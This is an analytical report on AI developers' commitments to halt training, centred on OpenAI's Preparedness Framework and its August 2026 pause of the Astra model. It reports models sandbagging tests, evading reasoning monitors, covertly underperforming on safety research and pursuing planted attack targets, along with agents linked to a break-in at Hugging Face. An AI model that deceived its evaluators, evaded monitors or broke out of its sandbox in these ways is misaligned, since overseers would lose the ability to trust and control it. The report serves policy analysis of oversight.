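A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If the model breaks into a well-defended system, testers know it has that ability, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Someone else may later get more out of it with better instructions or software.

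Testers try to narrow the gap by drawing out as much of a model's ability as they can, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI tests a model at its most powerful settings, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If it planned to publish the weights, it would also retrain the model for the dangerous task, as an attacker could. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI had promised to test specially retrained versions more generally, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accuses the company of ignoring that promise.

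Elicitation is especially difficult in the middle of training. A pretraining checkpoint has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or use tools. It may score far below what it could achieve after a little more training, so testers may need to give it some of that training to get a meaningful result.

OpenAI's 2025 framework acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. The commentary objects that a company deciding whether to continue needs an upper bound, a level that the model's ability almost certainly doesn't exceed. It suggests adding a safety buffer to the score, large enough to cover what better elicitation and tests might reveal. The 2025 framework has no such buffer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify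 their size.

Another way to get an upper bound is to test a model on easier tasks that it would have to manage before it could do the dangerous thing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, recommends this approach. If the model can't do one of these easier tasks, even after testers have retrained it, given it every useful tool and let several copies work together, it very probably lacks the dangerous ability. For instance, a model that can't find simple flaws in unprotected software won't find subtle ones in a well-defended bank's systems. But if the model passes the easier task, testers have learned little about whether it can do the harder one. OpenAI's governance framework likewise describes tests that can help rule out a threshold but can't establish that a model has reached it.

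### Models that underperform on purpose

All these detection methods work badly if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging can prevent a pause entirely by keeping the model's score below the alert threshold, so that nobody orders a more thorough evaluation and training continues. The model may then become better at hiding what it can do.

OpenAI lists two possible remedies for sandbagging. Testers can use an elicitation method that overcomes it, or the company can replace the score with a cautious estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. The second remedy is useful only if somebody already suspects the model. OpenAI places sandbagging among its research categories, for which it describes potential responses, not firm requirements.

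OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports an experiment in which testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra deliberately underperformed on tests without the monitors detecting it. It also controlled its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But a company can't fully rely on those tests either, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of how often the model writes in its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored. The measure would miss any such thoughts that the model didn't write down. The Indian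 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that they set thresholds that block further progress.

Retraining a model on the dangerous task is one of the better defences against deliberate underperformance on tests, because each round of training pushes the model towards its best performance. Testers can also compare its dangerous abilities with its general ones. If a model writes excellent software but is worse than its predecessor at finding flaws in software, testers have reason to suspect that it is underperforming deliberately.

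### Proof that a model is dangerous, or failure to rule it out

Tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so a company will often have evidence that points to danger without proving it. Depending on the standard it has chosen, the company may stop training only when it has shown that the model crossed the threshold, or whenever it cannot rule that out.

Under the METR template, a company must put protections in place if a model has a hazardous ability, or if the company lacks reasonably strong evidence that the model does not. Until the protections are ready, the company halts development and deployment of its frontier models as necessary.

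The choice also affects how well a company tests. If a pause requires proof, a company with weak tests will find less of it and pause less often than a company with good ones. If doubt is enough, a company with weak tests has to keep its models paused or better protected until it can produce convincing evidence. This incentive to test well is a strong argument for the second standard.

False alarms will become more common as models master the easier tests, because a company may then be unable to rule out a dangerous ability in almost any new model. How much this matters depends on what an alarm requires of the company. Under METR's template, a false alarm obliges a company to finish protections that it would probably need soon anyway, which is tolerable. If each false alarm meant abandoning a model, companies would be tempted to redefine the threshold.

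In the 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the halt for models that reach the Critical level and leaves it to the Safety Advisory Group to weigh the evidence. In practice the company has sometimes been more cautious. Its governance framework reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, but this doesn't commit the company to doing so again. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company applied the standard to Astra on 7 August, 25 days before announcing that Astra met the threshold.

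### Testing that depends on release plans

OpenAI's 2025 framework ties routine tests to deployments and calls for testing a checkpoint still in development only if forecasts justify it. This leaves a gap, because OpenAI would have no forecast to justify testing a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The framework also doesn't describe how OpenAI makes its forecasts, how often it updates them, or how high a risk they must show. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2023 version was better on this point, because it suggested that OpenAI would predict when a model would reach a threshold and prepare safeguards in advance.

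Developers usually make such a forecast by training several smaller models with increasing amounts of compute, testing each one, and extending the trend to the size of the planned run. METR builds its template around this method. Under the template, before a company trains a larger model, it must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next increase in compute will not take the model past any threshold for which protections are missing. A third party must approve the safety case, and training may then continue only as far as it allows.

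Developers can use a forecast based on smaller models to stop a large model's training run before it begins. But the forecast assumes that the large model will follow the same trend, and testers may not notice an error until they test the large model.

OpenAI has moved in this direction since the summer of 2026. In August, it held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. In September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. In November, OpenAI wrote that it now evaluates models at every stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. These steps close much of the gap, although the September guidelines were early and OpenAI was still turning them into a framework.

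### How far below the danger line to set the alarm

Testing takes time and money, so no company tests continuously, and a model can cross a capability threshold between two tests. The warning level therefore has to be set far enough below the threshold that a test catches the model before it crosses.

Suppose that a model's score on a hacking test rises by 10 points each time its training compute doubles, and that the model becomes dangerous at 70. The company tests it at every fourfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the score can rise by 20 points between tests. To find the right level for the alarm, the company subtracts that possible rise from the danger line:

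alarm level = danger line − (points per doubling × doublings between tests) = 70 − (10 × 2) = 50

If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 and gains 20 points between tests, one that scores 49 can safely continue, because it will reach only 69 by the next test. A model that scores 55 has to stop or get stronger protections now, because it would otherwise reach 75 by the next test and would have passed 70 some time before it.

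The company should also treat its score as a lower bound on the model's ability. If better elicitation might reveal another 10 points, the alarm should be set at 40. If training continues while testers spend weeks on their analysis, it should be set even lower.

If progress is twice as fast as the company believes, each doubling of compute adds 20 points, and the score can rise by 40 points between tests. A model that scores 49 stays below the alarm at 50, then scores 89 on the next test. It crosses the danger line when its compute has slightly more than doubled, so almost two thirds of the compute spent between the two tests goes into training a model that is already dangerous. The company could prevent this by lowering the alarm to 30, or by keeping it at 50 and testing at every doubling. But it may not discover the faster pace until the model scores 89.

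### Why compute is a poor clock

The example assumes a steady link between compute and ability, which RL weakens. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning, which it trains through RL, can produce new abilities with less training than its earlier methods needed. The same amount of compute may then add 10 points in one phase of training and 30 in another.

Better tools can also raise a model's score without any training, so a company that tracks only compute can underestimate what its model can do. Suppose a model scores 45 and passes. Before the next test, engineers give it better software for analysing programs, which adds 15 points, and a fourfold increase in compute adds the expected 20. The model now scores 80, but the company would have expected 65 based on compute alone.

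The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. METR's template addresses this limitation with two rules for repeating a full evaluation. A company repeats it for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. Effective compute accounts for better methods, so a technique that gets the same result from half the operations counts as a doubling. The company also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements from tools and other changes made after training.

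Six months between tests may be too long for a company whose research is speeding up. At the pace of self-improvement that OpenAI classes as Critical, a new model generation every four weeks, six generations would pass in that time. METR wrote the template for developers that are not yet at the frontier, and warns that the template's measures for frontier models may be inadequate for the leading companies.

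### The intervals that companies use now

The current frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no fixed interval between tests. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. After each round of post-training, it makes a quicker check for any large change in ability. It may test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer. This flexibility is sensible because any fixed interval can become too long. But the alert thresholds are supposed to give warning before the next full assessment, so outsiders can't judge whether the buffer is wide enough without knowing when that assessment will take place.

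OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests to deployments. The reviews OpenAI described in November 2026 take place when a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its September guidelines would add a check before a frontier RL run continues. A model could still cross a threshold between checks during a long run, so OpenAI would also need tests within the run, at intervals short enough for its alarm level.

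## What must stop, who decides and when training may resume

OpenAI's promise to halt training is one line in a table of thresholds. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI doesn't define "development" or describe a Critical standard, so what must stop and when it may resume depend largely on the company's own interpretation.

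### What "halt further development" covers

Pretraining and large RL runs must count as development, because a model gains most of its abilities through them. It is much less clear whether the promise covers the other things a company does with a model.

A pause can't sensibly cover all training. The safeguards that OpenAI suggests for High models include teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and erasing hazardous knowledge from it, and both change the weights. If OpenAI stopped all fine-tuning (extra training on a small, chosen set of examples), it couldn't build some of the protections it needs. But fine-tuning can also make a model more capable, so a company can't exempt all of it either. A workable rule might allow fine-tuning for safety and then require a test of whether the model's dangerous abilities have grown.

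Testing raises the same problem. OpenAI has experts attack its safeguards to find out whether they work. It also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past simplified, weaker versions of the company's security controls. These tests require running the model, often with tools, which is how the July break-in at Hugging Face happened. A halt that allows testing therefore needs rules about where the tests run and who monitors them. It should also cover testers who retrain a model to bring out its most dangerous abilities, since they may create a more dangerous model than the one the company stopped training.

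Internal use probably falls outside the promise, because an employee who uses a saved checkpoint isn't developing it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to stop work on a successor. The clause doesn't specify whether OpenAI must halt development of one model or of every model at that level. Elsewhere, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for any model "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. A stronger successor to a Critical model would almost certainly meet that description, so OpenAI would have to apply those safeguards from the start, but wouldn't necessarily have to stop training the successor.

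OpenAI first acted on these rules on 7 August 2026. It had concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. Deciding activity by activity is a reasonable way to manage risk, because a small experiment in a sealed environment is much safer than a huge RL run with network access. It also means that nobody could have predicted from the promise alone which work would stop.

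### Whether a written plan is enough

Taken literally, the clause requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, so the company could end a halt by describing them in a document before anyone had built or tested them. The cybersecurity version is even looser because OpenAI promises to specify "safeguards and security controls standards", although the word "standards" may be a drafting slip.

OpenAI would also have to decide what the document should contain. An appendix to its framework lists example safeguards, such as security staff on call around the clock and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, but it covers only High models. OpenAI had no Critical models in 2025, so it had some reason to wait before setting a standard for them. But a company that sets its standard after a halt has begun does so when it has the most to gain from a low standard.

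A separate requirement makes up for much of this. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during its development, which a written description alone can't do. The two rules fit together if OpenAI halts until it knows what protections the model needs and continues only once they work, which is a much stronger promise than the halt clause alone.

OpenAI's framework does not fully specify how to decide whether training may resume. Before a deployment, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group studies a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI could use the same kind of report before restarting a training run, but the framework describes it only for deployments.

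OpenAI has sometimes applied the stricter reading. In August, it kept many Astra workloads paused until staff had moved them into environments that met its new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

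Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, had a clearer condition. The company would pause training if a model in pretraining matched one that needed the third level of Anthropic's security standards and that security was not yet in place. In the text that METR quotes, Anthropic would resume only when it had implemented the standard and "established it is sufficient for the model". Because Anthropic had published the standard in advance, it had less room to weaken the standard during a pause.

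### How other companies' promises compare

Google DeepMind and Meta have moved away from explicit promises to stop. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached its warning thresholds before protections were ready, it would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. Its current rules for accepting risk have no such sentence, only the condition on security.

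Meta made a similar change. In its older framework, it promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not mitigate the risk. In the matching sentence of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it promises only to apply a table of measures. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published in April, called this version "more rigorous". It is more rigorous in two respects. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is an easier test to meet than whether it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta will also develop such a model only once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated", whereas before it only had to identify adequate ones.

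METR's template contains a fuller rule than any of these.

| Framework | Trigger | What stops | Condition for resuming | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A model reaches the Critical level | "Further development" | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level without adequate security | Further development, by implication | Security reaches the recommended level, or the company otherwise judges it adequate | No named person or committee |
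| Meta, April 2026 | A model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Development and deployment, by implication | Safeguards are defined, implemented and validated | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the model's risk level |
| METR's template | Training would go further than an approved safety case allows, or the company can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting a full evaluation | Improvement of the general capabilities of the model, and of others at least as capable | An approved safety case and confirmed security | A company committee and an outside organisation approve the safety case |

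Some smaller developers are more precise than the leading companies on particular points. According to METR's December 2025 survey, G42 promises to pause "further capabilities development", which leaves room for safety work on the same model. Magic, an American start-up, promises to halt if its models pass certain general benchmarks before it has built adequate tests for dangerous abilities, and to resume when the tests are ready. This covers a case the other companies mostly neglect, in which a company can't tell whether its models have dangerous abilities.

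xAI had made no promise to halt development at that point, but the newer framework from xAI (2026) draws on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models, whose signatories agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

### METR's fuller rule

METR's template answers most of the questions that OpenAI's clause leaves open. It defines development as improving a model's general capabilities, so a company can continue testing and safety research during a halt. The company must also stop improving every other model that is at least as capable as the halted one, which prevents it from using its chips to train a similar model.

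Two details could still cause problems. A company that trained a model only to be better at hacking could argue that it had not improved the model's *general* capabilities. The security rule also gives the company four weeks from the start of an evaluation before it must halt, which could be too long if progress is very fast. The approved safety case would limit how far training could go in that time, so the second problem is serious only if the safety case is wrong.

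METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists protections for each level of risk, some of which must be in place before a company develops a model at that level. For a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the company first needs security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. A company that followed this rule would need to halt only if a model turned out more capable than forecast. METR warns that the listed protections may not be sufficient, but a company that publishes such a list has at least committed to it before knowing what it would lose by halting.

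### What happens if OpenAI's leadership declines to halt

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

The advisory group couldn't stop leadership from continuing training. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The group's recommendation and reasons would be on record, and employees could ask for a summary. But OpenAI wants recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so its guidance doesn't encourage drastic advice.

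Refusing to halt might not break the rules. OpenAI's leadership may accept "any residual risks", though it is unclear whether that includes the risks of a training run. Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework, after the advisory group gives its view, so it could rewrite the clause. OpenAI's legal compliance document doesn't add a firmer rule. Under that document, a model may proceed to further development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the only stated consequence if the risk is too high is that OpenAI won't deploy the model.

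The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and its committee can demand reports. To intervene in time, the board would have to know that leadership had rejected a recommendation to halt. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't promise to alert it when this happens. An employee could report a violation through the company's policy for raising concerns. The public might hear nothing, because OpenAI commits to publishing its findings for major deployments, not for training runs.

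OpenAI's arrangement at least makes clear who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority. Google DeepMind's framework is an example. Its governance section, which the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls "thin", is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming who makes the final decision.

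A chief executive who holds the decision can stop a run at once and can't blame a committee afterwards, but also answers for the company's revenue and its position against rivals, and a halt harms both. A company can reduce this conflict by making it easier to stop a run than to continue it. OpenAI now does this for the most serious monitoring alerts, and expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. METR's template applies the same principle to a whole training run by requiring the company to stop unless its committee and an outside organisation approve the next stage. Under OpenAI's halt clause, by contrast, a run continues unless leadership decides to stop it.

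### Saving a run and restarting it

To restart a run smoothly, engineers need more than the model's weights. Most training algorithms keep running averages of recent adjustments, often two extra numbers per weight, and use them to set the size of the next adjustment. Engineers save these averages with the checkpoint, along with the run's position in the training data and the exact version of the code. If they lose any of this, they can still continue the run, but the model may learn erratically for a while or see some data twice.

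RL is harder to restart because the model learns by acting in a software environment, which a safety pause often leads the company to change. Some tasks may stop working once engineers cut off network access or replace a shared service. The company then has to repair or drop those tasks, and the resulting model may differ from the one it planned.

The latest checkpoint may also be the wrong place to resume. If training was rewarding bad behaviour, as OpenAI suspects it was before the July incident, the latest checkpoint has learned the most bad behaviour. Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes some of it but wastes the compute used since then. A good resumption condition would therefore require the company to test the checkpoint as well as the new safeguards. None of the clauses in the table explicitly requires this, although METR's would probably cover it through the safety case.

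### Preparing for a pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training if one proves necessary". During the pause, it would work on the missing security or other protections while its partners kept access to the models they already used. This continued access matters financially because the company could still sell its existing models while training was paused.

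The main cost of a pause is lost time on expensive chips. Suppose a company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day, whether or not it uses them. If it starts designing its safeguards when the pause begins and takes ten weeks, with all the chips idle, it wastes $336 million. If it does eight weeks of that work beforehand, the pause lasts two weeks. If it also has useful work ready for three quarters of the chips, it wastes $16.8 million, a twentieth as much. The advance work isn't free, but engineers can do it while training continues. With a shorter pause, the company also starts earning income from the new model sooner.

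OpenAI's experience suggests that late preparation is expensive. In August, OpenAI wrote that bringing its research environments up to the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its staff had to examine each paused workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The company would have needed much of this work in any case, but it could have done more of it before an emergency. The 2025 framework already committed it to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. The same revision lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards. A drill could have shown whether staff knew who could order a stop and which jobs to shut down first.

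Staff also need a plan for what to work on during a pause. Engineers who build RL environments can strengthen sandboxes, and researchers can test the model or study why it misbehaved. If they have nothing useful to do, some will press for an early restart and others may leave for a competitor that is still training.

Contracts can make a pause harder to sustain. A company that has promised a customer a new model by a certain date, or has told investors to expect one, will face pressure to resume before its safeguards are ready. It can avoid some of this pressure by telling investors about the commitment before they invest, leaving delivery dates open, and negotiating the right to resell computing capacity it can't use. A company that hasn't prepared has to ask for such concessions after the pause has begun, when its bargaining position is weak.

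### Where the idle chips go

A company could use the chips idled by a pause to run experiments that make its later training more efficient, which may defeat part of the purpose of the pause. Suppose a run has eight weeks left when the company pauses it for two. If researchers use the chips to find a method that needs half as much compute, the rest of the run takes four weeks. The company finishes six weeks after the pause began, two weeks earlier than if it had never paused.

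The purpose of the halt is to get safeguards in place, not to delay the model, so this matters less than it otherwise would. But the company planned its tests for a slower run, so before resuming, it should at least work out a new testing schedule and a new alarm level.

Even METR's rule doesn't fully close this gap, because it forbids improving models as capable as the paused one, while many experiments on training methods use much smaller models. A stricter commitment would reserve the freed chips for safety research, testing and existing customers. It would be hard to apply because safety and capability research overlap. For example, an experiment on why a model cheats at its tasks may also show how to make the model better at those tasks.

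OpenAI's August pause shows how hard it is to draw that line. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, which is the right order. It said the smaller-scale training it continued in the meantime was meant to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. The same work could also have taught it how to train the larger model more efficiently. OpenAI did not break down its compute use in the announcement.

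## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work at different times because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Only the second reason falls under the company's promise to halt training.

### The finding of 7 August

OpenAI made its first stop straight after the break-in, pausing inference (running a model rather than adjusting its weights) for any frontier research run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. RL consists largely of running a model on tasks, so this probably interrupted a good deal of training too. In early August, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI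 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and tests. It also promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

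The finding was tentative, but some news coverage reported it as confirmed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly explained on 10 August that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, published later that month, said in its headline that models had reached the threshold. OpenAI did not publicly conclude this until 1 September. The difference matters because the halt clause covers only models that have reached the Critical level.

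### What stopped and what continued

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. This disclosure, the earlier announcement and an update on 1 September together give a fairly full list of what the company did.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When or how it resumed |
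|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code or internet-capable tools | Paused it immediately after the July incident | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Stopped it for two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| The largest planned RL run | Held it back | Restarted on 28 August |
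| Astra work below the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August | Each workload could resume once it met the requirements |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Held some of them back | Some were still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra training and tests that met the requirements | Let them continue | Not applicable |

None of the three announcements mentions a stop to pretraining or quantifies the pause. OpenAI wrote that "a significant number" of workloads were still paused on 18 August, but didn't give the total or the share of its computing power involved, so outsiders can't tell whether most of its frontier research stopped or only a small part.

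OpenAI hasn't given the dates of the two-week pause, and its explanations differ slightly. Its 18 August post attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and the Astra evidence. In its 1 September update, OpenAI places the pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and says the purpose was to harden the training infrastructure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also connects the pause to the incident. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in, it ended around 3 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra. It may have begun later. But the part of the stoppage that looks most like a training pause was probably a response to a containment failure, and would have happened even if Astra had proved mediocre at hacking.

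The hold on the largest run is easier to connect to Astra, because OpenAI later said it had held back larger runs for future versions of the model. It was therefore delaying Astra's successors while preparing Astra for release.

### What work had to satisfy before it resumed

Most of the new requirements concerned the environment where a model runs. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model, and for software that a model's output could compromise. It cut riskier workloads off from the internet so that one compromised service should not be enough to let a model out. It also removed shared services that agents might attack and began testing the barriers continuously with simulated attacks. The strictest requirements applied to Astra and all other cybersecurity work.

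OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. Before July, it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had left some other training and testing with tools unmonitored. It then required monitoring for all RL and evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 7 August for every use of Astra with tools. Detectors look for signs of trouble in the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

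OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If 10,000 chips are running monitored models, the monitors need about another 2,000. Training also uses compute to update the weights, which the estimate does not cover, so total training compute did not necessarily rise by 20%. OpenAI cautions that the overhead varies a lot between workloads. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek.

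The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first flag. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack like July's, which took days, but it might not be fast enough to interrupt a better hacker.

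The vaguest requirement was for more evidence of alignment. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would establish this evidence before proceeding with the largest run, but it did not specify what test or score would be sufficient. When it restarted the run ten days later, it said only that "new safety and security requirements" were in place.

OpenAI did publish some relevant results. In one experiment, testers gave models the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test involved in the July incident, and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued the planted targets in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is a limited reason to restart the run, because the run would train a later model and more RL can change how a model behaves. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised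 Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, to emphasise that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

### Whether OpenAI followed its halt clause

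OpenAI did not halt Astra's development. On 18 August it wrote that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, and nothing in its announcements suggests that this work stopped. Axios reported that the company would "slow down development on Astra" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

One argument that OpenAI kept its promise is that the halt clause had not yet taken effect, because in August OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical. On this reading, everything it did in August was voluntary. By the time it announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, it considered the safeguards ready, and the largest run had resumed four days earlier. The clause may therefore never have required OpenAI to stop anything. The text allows this reading, but it makes the promise nearly worthless, since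 a company could always delay the formal finding until its safeguards were finished.

The other argument is that the clause took effect on 7 August and OpenAI satisfied it almost immediately. The clause requires only *specified* safeguards, and OpenAI specified stricter controls in the same post that announced the finding. The weakness of this argument is that some Astra training may have continued before there was a finished standard for it to meet. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had "defined and started implementing" its stronger requirements over the preceding weeks, but it didn't state when it finished defining them or call the result a Critical standard.

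OpenAI's conduct better fits the framework's separate duty to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development. A company can reasonably claim to meet that duty by stopping unsafe work and allowing safe work. But in its 1 September post, OpenAI said only of release that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". For development, it described what it did but did not say whether its safeguards met that standard.

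The pause is most accurately described as OpenAI halting work that did not meet its security requirements. Under the written clause in OpenAI's framework, a model's capability determines whether its development stops. OpenAI instead used capability to determine how secure the environment must be, and allowed any workload that met the requirement to continue. It never announced that it was replacing the clause.

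The new rule is stronger than the clause in some respects. It covers tests and internal use with tools, which the word "development" doesn't clearly include. The July attack happened during a test. The rule also gives engineers something specific to fix. But unlike the clause, it doesn't guarantee that a dangerous model will stop improving. OpenAI can keep training a Critical model indefinitely if it can build good enough sandboxes, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much one trusts them.

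### Astra's classification and release

OpenAI's evidence for the Critical designation was strong but narrower than the definition of Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On OpenAI's newer version of that test, it found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it built an attack on a well-defended browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

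However, the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and these expert tests involved one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI must have had further evidence or been willing to extrapolate. Extrapolating seems sensible here, because a model that can break software of this quality can probably break a lot of other software, and clearing a dangerous model would be a worse mistake than restricting a safe one.

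OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with a final classification of Critical for cybersecurity. The company called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work. For customers who build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task ends, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

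When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse, which were about one in 12 in Astra's tests.

OpenAI's public accounts describe a limited role for outsiders. The system card says that Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, helped measure Astra's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. OpenAI also mentions external teams that looked for ways around the safeguards. These tests help show whether Astra was safe to sell, but not whether the research environments were safe enough to restart a large RL run. Neither the 18 August post nor the 1 September update mentions an outside organisation checking the environments. In August, OpenAI wrote that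 it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

Astra was the only Critical model until 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Exame reported. Both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement. Within three months, OpenAI was selling new flagship models classified at a level that had once called for a halt.

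### The rewriting of the framework

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected, though it did not quite promise, to update its framework before any model became Critical. The Astra finding came almost 16 months later, and OpenAI announced the rewrite only after that, on 18 August. The lack of a standard was publicly known, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" its response to Critical capabilities.

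The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 left the Critical standard as undefined as before. In announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

By early December 2026, OpenAI had described its new practices in a series of posts but did not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework. In its September guidelines on training, OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star", so a run could presumably go ahead with something less rigorous. OpenAI wrote in November only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions made at the safety reviews between stages, which leaves open whether the group sees every one.

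The 2025 halt clause apparently remains OpenAI's official rule, while the company follows a newer one that it has set out only piecemeal. That makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI is keeping its rules. The framework includes a procedure for changes, but OpenAI has described none for changing a practice it has announced in a blog post.

### The second pause, in September

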